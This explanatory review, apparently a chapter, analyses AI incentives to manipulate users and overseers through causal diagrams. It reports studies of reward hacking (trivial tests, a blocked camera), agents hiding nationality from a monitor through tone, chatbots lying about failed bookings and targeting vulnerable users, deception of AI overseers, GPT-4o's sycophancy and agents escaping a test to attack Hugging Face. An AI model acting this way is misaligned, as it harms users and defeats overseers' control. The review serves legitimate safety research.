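Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because in the simulation's equation for interests, showing an article raises interest in it whatever the recommender's reason for showing it. An accurate recommender also shows people the same topics repeatedly, which speeds up the drift. The path-specific objective removes only the extra drift that comes from rewarding recommenders for having changed their users. Interests in this simulation aren't stable, so a recommender with no incentive to change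 them can still change them a lot.

Drift is also an indirect measure of the incentive to manipulate. In a different simulation, good recommendations might broaden people's interests while manipulative ones kept them narrow. A path-specific objective could then remove the incentive while increasing drift. The amount of drift also doesn't determine how much harm it does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what desirable behaviour towards users' preferences would look like, so they had no corrected score like the one in the barging example.

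### Estimating how preferences would have changed

Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the natural distribution because they had the simulation's equations. The designers of a real recommender would have only records of what users saw and chose. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also from 2022, tests whether such records are enough.

The method assumes a formula for how people choose, in which they are more likely to pick items that match their preferences. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, put through the formula, predict the user's next choice well. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the designers let it pick a list of items. They then use the network and the formula to draw a simulated choice from the list, add the list and the choice to the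 history, and repeat.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each and used 7,500 of them for training. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the available content would satisfy more easily, but the network was not given this rule. Its estimates were nearly as good as those of an ideal observer that was given the rule, even when the assumed formula for choices was somewhat wrong. The network also predicted how preferences would change under a random recommender that it had no data on.

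The researchers then trained recommenders to maximise long-term engagement, with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. They scored the items users chose against the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under a random recommender. The table gives the sum of the three scores.

| Recommender | Actual score | Score estimated by the learned model |
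|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| **Penalty** | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| **No penalty, trained on the learned model** | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| **Penalty, trained on the learned model** | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised recommenders score well, as expected, because they were trained on these same standards. The more useful finding is that a recommender trained on the learned model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users (15.52 against 16.05). The learned model also ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, as the actual scores do.

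However, the model's errors were largest for the recommenders that shifted preferences most. The first recommender in the table scored −1.09 when judged by the preferences users would have had under a random recommender, but the model's estimate was 2.05, probably because this recommender produces user histories unlike those in the training data. A designer could use the model to compare recommenders, but relying on its score for a single one would be risky.

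The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers had deliberately designed the simulation so that manipulation could raise engagement. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers note that this may not be true in real settings. With real users, designers could check the model's predictions about choices but not its estimates of preferences.

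### Training against deception

Sahbane and colleagues (2023) trained a signaller in two small games. The first is the signalling game in which a weak player can defend to look strong. In the second, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to the target, who bets on the true one. The signaller gains when the bet is right, but in 10% of rounds it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the true number is 2).

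They compared path-specific objectives with shielding, which replaces an unsafe policy with a safe one. For the path-specific objective, they cut the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's. Shielding starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever the algorithm finds a better policy, it checks that policy for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it finds none.

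Sahbane and colleagues report whether each trained policy was deceptive and describe its performance in words. The table adds deception rates and average rewards calculated from the rules of the games. For the betting game, the calculations assume that the signaller gets a reward of 1 for a correct bet and 2 for the profitable wrong one, and that a signaller that has learned nothing reports at random.

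| Training | Signalling game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | deceives in 10% of rounds, reward 2.9 | deceives in 10% of rounds, reward 1.1 |
| **Path-specific objective** | honest, reward 2.8 | learns nothing, reward 0.4 |
| **Shielding** | honest, reward 2.8 | honest, reward 1.0 |

In the betting game, the signaller can earn a reward only by influencing the target, so cutting the arrow leaves it with nothing to learn. Shielding avoids this problem because it rules out deception but still allows honest influence. However, it needs a safe policy to start from and a check of every situation, which would quickly become impractical in larger games. It also relies on the definition of deception, so it would presumably miss the problem in the vault example.

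The target's policy was fixed in both games, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand. The experiment therefore shows that the two methods can be implemented, but gives little evidence about how a network would learn to deceive an overseer who is also learning.

More recent work uses language models as the agents. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) covers three tasks, including simulated shopping and search, in which raters don't see everything the agent does. Training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three. A redesigned evaluation game brought it close to 0% while agents still succeeded at the tasks. Honesty also lowered reward in a role-playing task, where the honest agents admitted their mistakes and got low scores from the reward model.

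Hidden scores offer another way to detect such behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small tasks that score an agent's safety separately from the reward it sees. In a task with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, the agents' visible reward averaged 25.80 and their hidden score only 12.30. But in a task about interruption, the same kind of agent had a higher hidden score (41.27) than visible reward (−1.64).

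### What experimenters choose when they build the graph

Because experimenters know the graph, they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the one path they changed. They can also calculate counterfactual quantities that experiments on real people can't provide. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a known gap between the agent's reward and the true objective into a small cleaning task, which makes it possible to measure exactly how much a remedy closes it.

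But experimenters know the graph only because they chose it, and their choices can determine the result. Uesato and colleagues gave their agents an accurate overseer. Farquhar and colleagues could separate interests from loyalty because the simulation stores them as different variables. The pattern that Krueger and colleagues found holds only if user types are about equally common at the start and loyalty changes faster than interests. More runs of the simulation can't show whether real users meet these conditions.

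A simulation also can't reveal an influence that nobody included. The users in the recommender simulation never talk to each other or get tired of a topic, so a recommender can't learn to exploit these behaviors, and the behaviors can't protect users from the recommender.

Simulated users based on language models may behave in ways that experimenters didn't specify. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 such users only action and horror films. The users tended to rate those genres higher over time, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and to rate very different genres lower. No equation in the recommender's code produced this effect. It may reflect how people respond to repeated exposure, or only what the language model has learned from text about people. The researchers call for further validation on other datasets. Experimenters don't know the causal graph of such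 users and have to infer it from behaviour, as they would with real people.

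## Experiments with trained language models

Language models have habits from earlier training, so experimenters can't write down a model's full causal graph as they can for a simulated user. But they can choose what the model is rewarded for, and so add or cut a path from its actions to the reward. They can then test whether the model behaves as the incentive in the diagram predicts, and whether cutting the path removes the behaviour.

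### Optimising one step at a time

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) comes closest to answering both questions. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might block a sensor and then exploit not being observed.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses each action to maximise its reward now plus the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximises only

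immediate reward + approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to predict this without observing what the action led to.

Suppose an assistant will write a report in its second step. In its first step it can write a short note, do research for the report, or befriend the rater. The numbers are again invented.

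| First step | Reward now | Gain in the report's rating | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write a note** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Do research** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Befriend the rater** | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An ordinary agent befriends the rater and gains 5. It would do this even if it also received the approval, because research would then bring a total of only 4. An agent that maximized only its immediate reward would write the note. The MONA agent compares 1 for the note, 2 for the research and 0 for the friendship, so it does the research. The overseer only needs to see no reason to approve of befriending the rater, and doesn't have to notice that it is a problem.

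The theorem in *MONA* applies the graphical criterion for control incentives to this difference. Let aᵢ be the action at step i and sᵢ the state it produces. For an ordinary agent, a path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

leads to the reward rⱼ at each later step j, so the agent can have a control incentive on every state and reward from step i onwards. A MONA agent's utility at step i doesn't include the later rewards, so no later state lies on a path to it. That leaves possible control incentives only on sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval.

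The assistant can still influence the approval. If it convinces the overseer, within the first step, that befriending the rater is a valuable form of research, the approval for befriending may rise above 2, in which case the MONA agent befriends the rater.

### Code, loans and a camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods gave the same reward at each step and differed only in whether training credited an action with later rewards.

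In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

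Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers created room for improvement artificially by telling it to act as a "bad programmer". They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor, also a language model, penalised rewrites that referred to nationality. The researchers generated the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality (accept Welsh applicants, reject English ones) but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision scored 1 and the other scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

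MONA agents scored about 0.4, and ordinary agents scored higher. The monitor penalised almost nothing in either group, because the ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year. The rewrite for a Welsh teacher was favourable, while the one for an otherwise identical English teacher stressed how little money she had left. To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' barely changed.

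The ordinary agents may not have learned to evade the monitor. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed it only through tone. The researchers think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training. The agent never acted on the incentive to mention nationality openly, which illustrates the gap between learned and optimal policies.

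The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid without a language model. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two. Agents that planned several steps ahead learned to block the camera, and MONA agents with accurate approval didn't. The researchers also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the behaviour once training no longer rewarded it. This is the most direct evidence that cutting the path removes the behaviour, since the agent had already learned it.

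A fourth environment gave a less clear result, which the researchers left out of their main findings. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could outbid the other in exactly half of them. Both could have earned more over the whole series by taking turns to win at a very low price, and the researchers expected ordinary training to discover this. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, but despite this incentive they settled on bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers think the complicated learning set-up was probably the cause.

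### The overseer's foresight

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers gave each rewrite to a frozen model and based the approval on that model's decision. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through tone, and nationality again affected the loans. This is because a diagram of this variation has a path from the rewrite through the decision to the approval.

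When approval is based on prediction, an agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder wouldn't have approved it. Almost by definition, a MONA agent earns less of the training reward than an ordinary one. This was desirable in the loan task because the extra reward came from using nationality, but a designer can't always tell whether the lost reward would have come from cheating or from ingenuity.

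Two further theorems show that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward the expert would go on to earn, and that it is optimal if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn. Real overseers will fall short of the second condition. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the approval and found that agents then had to look further ahead to perform well, which brings back some of the risk. The 2026 follow-up that used a learned model of approval had a similar problem, as its agents were less capable than those with ideal approval.

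A shorter horizon isn't always safer or less rewarding. The researchers constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also set up a reward hack by accident, if the first step happens to earn a high reward. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring instead.

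### Training on users' approval

A chatbot can influence its feedback in many ways that take only one or two replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, then trained it to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training.

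The four kinds of conversation gave the model different routes to a good rating:

- **Therapy.** Some users wanted support for a harmful habit and gave good ratings when they got it.
- **Bookings.** The model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. In the simulation they enjoyed it if they did, which improved their later ratings.
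- **Politics.** Users gave better ratings to replies that agreed with them.

Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The therapy model encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Before training, the model had behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

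Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. When just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with everyone else. Suppose a susceptible user gives a reward of 1 for harmful encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and other users do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice then earns 0.98 on average, only 2% less than the maximum of 1 earned by targeting susceptible users. The model still learned to target them, presumably because training adjusts it after individual conversations, where the choice changes the reward from 0 to 1.

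In a causal diagram, targeting requires an information link from the user's character to the model's decision. Here the link was the background that accompanied each conversation. Another language model wrote these backgrounds, with instructions to imply that susceptible users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Targeting still emerged when the background didn't mention gullibility, so removing the obvious label didn't remove the link. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it, though it can still learn what influences raters on average.

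The comparison between users also partly answers the question about removing the path, because the same trained model didn't offer encouragement to users who didn't reward it. Williams and colleagues didn't retrain the model with the path from influence to ratings cut, so we don't know whether that would have undone the behaviour with susceptible users. MONA's remedy wouldn't apply to the therapy and politics conversations, which each consisted of a single reply. In exploratory training over up to ten steps, the harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, although longer conversations might be expected to increase it by adding more paths. Williams and colleagues attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training.

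They tried two main remedies and found neither reliable. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Such scores were a poor guide to the harmful behaviour even without this remedy. Training on user ratings often left scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model was indistinguishable from the original on these tests.

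The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that treated the removed conversations as bad examples, and none was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. The tampering detector in the simulated apple-collecting task failed in the same way, because training still rewarded any form of influence that the detector missed. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

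No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice scenario is unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but a model may find those users harder to recognise in practice. The simulated backgrounds were written to suggest either gullibility or independence, and real conversations may contain weaker clues. For evidence about people, Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their factual answers and code.

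### Testing for intention

A model that encourages only susceptible users seems to be trying to win their approval. Williams and colleagues examined this by letting a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Its reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit, but rarely an openly harmful motive. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because training had rewarded the replies and the model now produced reasons to justify them. They draw no firm conclusion about intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

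In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied to language models a behavioural test of intention that does not rely on the model's stated reasons. For the booking model, a tester could state in the prompt that the user will give a good rating whatever the model replies. If the model then reported the error honestly, that would be evidence that it had been lying to get the rating.

This kind of test is harder to interpret with a language model than with a small agent. A guarantee in a prompt is only more text, and it may suggest to the model which answer the tester wants. If the booking model kept lying, the result would be as ambiguous as it was for the signaller that kept defending. A model trained on one narrow kind of conversation may also adapt badly to new circumstances, which makes its behaviour a weaker guide to its intentions. Findings about models from early 2024 may not apply to newer ones,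 which often reason at length before they answer.

### Incentives stated in a prompt

A related test, which needs no retraining, is to change the stated payoffs and see whether the model adapts. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) did this with six models in 13,590 scenarios. They varied the framing, from an explicit ban on manipulation to explicit permission, the incentive, from none to high, and the difficulty, which was meant to capture how much the model would need manipulation to succeed.

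The tasks included bargaining over tokens, arguing the false side of a debate, sharing a common pool of tokens in a village, selling a possibly defective product, promoting a candidate on a committee, and sorting someone's inbox under a hidden instruction to play down one topic. The table shows how strongly each factor affected the measure of manipulation in each task, averaged over the six models. Each task has its own measure, so the numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows.

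| Task | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining** | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| **Debate** | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| **Village** | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| **Sales** | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| **Committee** | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |
| **Inbox** | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |

The incentive mattered most in bargaining, where the prompt set a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating how much the tokens were worth. At 250, the penalty always exceeded the gain from lying, and five of the models nearly stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed, but it already lied fairly rarely. It was also the only model tested that didn't reason before answering. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, the five models behaved like agents with respect to this penalty even though their weights were frozen, because they adapted when the consequences of lying changed.

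In the sales task, by contrast, telling the model in the prompt that it would earn 10 or 100 points for each sale made almost no difference. Zaman and colleagues conclude that incentives stated in words have little effect unless they are built into the reward structure.

Their data support a narrower conclusion. They count the incentive in the committee task as built in, but their description of the prompts shows that it was only verbal, like those in the other four tasks. Bargaining is therefore the only task whose incentive changed the payoffs. They also compare incentive effects across tasks, despite warning that the sizes aren't comparable. Within its own task, the supposedly ineffective inbox incentive was about three-quarters as strong as framing, while the committee incentive was less than a third as strong as difficulty. The inbox result is also an average over models that differed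 widely, from 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to zero for GPT-5.5.

The theory suggests a simpler explanation for the contrast between bargaining and sales. Multiplying an agent's utility by ten doesn't change which policy is best, so a seller that already wants sales has no new reason to mislead anyone when a sale is worth 100 points instead of 10. The bargaining penalty does change which policy is best. On this reading, the models responded when the best choice changed and mostly didn't when only the stakes did. The difficulty results in sales fit too, since a more defective product gives a seller more to gain from hiding the truth. (It also gives the seller more defects to be wrong about, so the fit is loose.)

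Zaman and colleagues noticed that difficulty mattered most in tasks where the model could misstate facts, while framing or incentives mattered most in tasks where it could misstate or misuse its own future actions. Before running the inbox task, they registered three predictions about this pattern, and all three held. The evidence for a general division is still thin because there were only six tasks, and the overall difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant once they accounted for that small number (p = 0.106).

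A model's behaviour in one task was also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. In the first five tasks, the average correlation between the models' rankings in different tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The researchers didn't measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

### Influence on AI overseers

An incentive to influence an overseer matters only if the overseer can be influenced. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model could influence another that was overseeing it. In three of the paper's environments, one model asked another to approve a plan for handling personal data, a piece of code or a research report. Each request had a flaw that gave the overseer grounds to refuse it under a written policy. The prompt told the first model to win approval by persuasion,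 deception or coercion in some conversations, but not in the baseline.

Every model tested shifted decisions from rejection to approval. The table gives the average rise in the approval rate over the baseline, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Conversations with a valid attempt | All conversations with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceive** | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| **Persuade** | 17.7 | 18.9 |
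| **Coerce** | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The columns differ because models sometimes refused the instruction or broke its rules, for instance by lying when told only to persuade. The second column is more reliable evidence of causation because the researchers decided which conversations got the instruction, whereas the first column selects conversations by what the models did. A further analysis by Smith and colleagues suggests the true effect of attempting coercion was nearer 6 points than 15. The overseers never gave a threat as their reason for approving.

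The design also gave the influencing model an advantage unrelated to its skill. A baseline conversation ended at the overseer's first decision, but when the model was instructed to influence the overseer, the conversation continued after a rejection, for up to four messages from each side. Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 5% of flawed requests each time it decides, independently of earlier decisions. With four chances it would approve 19% of them, a rise of 14 points without any influence. The coercion results suggest that the real advantage was smaller, because approval rose by only 5.7 points in those conversations despite the same extra chances. Unless the threats made overseers more reluctant to approve, extra chances can't account for most of the 31.2-point rise with deception.

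Smith and colleagues also studied models that worked as equals. In negotiations over a meeting time, deception raised a model's score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulated research project, persuasion made a colleague 21 percentage points more likely to change direction.

These results matter for any method that uses one AI system to approve another's work, including MONA with an AI overseer. They show that a model's messages can have a large effect on approval by influencing the overseer's judgement, but not that a model would use this path without being told to, because the instruction supplied the motive. The inbox task has the same limitation because it also used a hidden instruction.

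Whether a model develops such a motive by itself depends partly on its traits before the training that the diagram describes. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that the same reinforcement learning led to different behaviour in a model with deliberately implanted traits than in a control model without them. A diagram containing only the reward and the overseer would be identical for both models, so to predict the behaviour, a modeller also needs to know which traits the model acquired in earlier training. Experiments with implanted traits can't establish how often ordinary training produces them.

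## Evidence from deployed systems

Deployed systems have real users and ordinary training histories, so evidence from them avoids the doubts about simulated raters and implanted traits. But outsiders rarely know exactly what went into the reward, and companies seldom retrain a product with one causal path removed to see what changes. The available evidence mostly concerns single arrows in the causal graph, such as whether users' ratings affect the reward or whether a system's output changes how people feel.

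### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and started restoring the earlier version the next day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

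The causal diagram is similar to the one in the report example, with the model's reply as the decision. One path runs from the reply through its quality to the primary signal, and another runs from the reply through the user's pleasure to the thumbs-up. Both signals affect the reward. The thumbs-up also depends on quality, which is why OpenAI found it useful.

A modeller who drew this diagram before the release would have seen a possible control incentive on the user's pleasure and could have predicted a drift towards flattery. But the diagram would have supported the same prediction about earlier versions, since OpenAI's first account describes user ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models. The April update changed the balance between the signals, which the diagram doesn't show.

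OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights of the reward signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how such changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings do the reverse. Adding the ratings with a weight of 0.6 leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.4. Halving the weight of the primary signal, without adding the ratings, leaves it ahead by 0.5. Making both changes puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.1.

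OpenAI also found that user memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In the diagram, memory is an information link from the user's character to the reply. Models trained on simulated feedback used a similar link to target susceptible users.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

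The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Flattery can improve all of these through the same path by which it improves the reward, so the test couldn't distinguish a better model from a more pleasing one. The test also created a second way to favour flattery, because if a company chooses which version to release by how users rate it, pleasing replies affect the choice even when ratings play no part in training. In the simulated news recommender, a similar selection step favoured influence on users that ordinary training didn't reward.

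OpenAI planned, among other remedies, to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would penalise flattery that users come to resent. But it would also make the reward depend on users' later attitudes, which the model can affect. A model could then get more reward by making its users easier to satisfy, as simulated recommenders did when researchers trained them on long-term engagement.

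OpenAI was describing its own product, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so the rollback doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI could find out by retraining the model with only that signal removed, but neither account mentions such an experiment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, but the model may have learned to flatter users without having approval as a goal.

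### How users rate harmful influence

A thumbs-up is a dangerous training signal if users give it to replies that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such ratings in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Anthropic employs two of the paper's four authors.

The study defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less consistent with those values. Because transcripts rarely show what a user truly values, the study mainly measures the potential for these harms. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if the chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot. A conversation has potential to distort a user's actions if they hand over a personal decision, such as by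 asking for the exact words to send to a partner.

The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard with only four levels.

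Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two severe forms were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values. These two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

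Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had made value judgements or taken actions at odds with their values.

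In the diagram, a path runs from the reply through the user's beliefs to the rating. A modeller could have predicted from this path that users would reward a reply that confirmed what they already wanted to believe. The diagram would also have needed to include whether the user noticed the harm to show the difference between the harms. Most users who adopted distorted beliefs kept them, so they had no reason to complain. The low ratings for distorted actions are less informative, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

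The higher ratings may also have other causes. People who want validation may both steer a conversation towards it and rate chatbots generously. If so, they would have rated a more careful reply highly too. The pattern held in every subject area, so differences between subjects alone don't explain it, but the data don't show how the same user would have rated a different reply. The ratings also applied to whole conversations and came only from users who chose to give them.

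Even if harmful influence raises ratings, it may not raise the reward. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those picked did not change substantially as the samples grew.

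Users' ratings therefore seem to affect the reward less in this system than a diagram with thumbs-up ratings as the utility would suggest. But the preference model didn't reliably discourage the harm. The prompts were artificial, and choosing among 32 replies applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. We would expect this if training on feedback were making the problem worse, but it could also mean that more vulnerable people had begun rating conversations, or that users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

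### What a feed does to its readers

Experiments can test a causal arrow from a system's output to a person's attitudes more directly than records of past conversations can. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the posts in each participant's feed on the social network X as it loaded, without X's help.

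A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans, studied during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days with an ordinary feed, some participants spent a week with the flagged posts moved far down their feeds. In a parallel experiment, others saw extra flagged posts. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

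An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the detailed results. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants, including controls** | 727 | 529 |
| **Change in exposure relative to controls** | −91.2% | +23.1% |
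| **Change in warmth relative to controls** | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| **95% confidence interval** | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Quattrociocchi, a researcher at the University of Rome La Sapienza, said that a two-point shift may look small but is meaningful in research on polarisation. But the confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the estimates. The post-experiment survey came a day after the study ended, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

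The experiment randomised who got which feed, so it is a real do-operation on the feed. It establishes the first half of the path for a control incentive, from the choice of posts to the reader's feelings. The second half would run from those feelings to whatever the ranking system maximises, which for a commercial feed is partly engagement. The experiment found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or favourites. The differences in reposts and favourites were all in the expected direction, so a larger study might detect an effect. Even then, people might repost more because they enjoyed the posts, not because the posts had made them more hostile.

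The simplest diagram of a manipulative feed would therefore have correctly shown that posts can change readers' feelings, but it might have wrongly shown that the ranking system gains from the change. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts drew no more than moderate political posts. A system that promotes political posts to increase engagement could make people more hostile purely as a side effect, and a path-specific objective wouldn't prevent that.

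The result is also relevant to the claim by Farquhar and colleagues that political preferences are stable enough to survive influence not aimed at them. Feelings about opponents aren't the same as political beliefs, but they changed after a week of reordered posts. But Piccardi and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 that found no effect on polarisation from showing posts in reverse chronological order or changing exposure to like-minded sources. The strength of this arrow seems to depend on which posts a change promotes or demotes.

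The experiment measured how a reordered feed can affect people. Because the researchers chose the order, it gives no direct evidence about what X's own algorithm learned to pursue.

### An evaluation with a path outside the diagram

In these cases, a modeller could have drawn the main variables in advance. That was harder for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't discover its agents' role until about a week after the attack.

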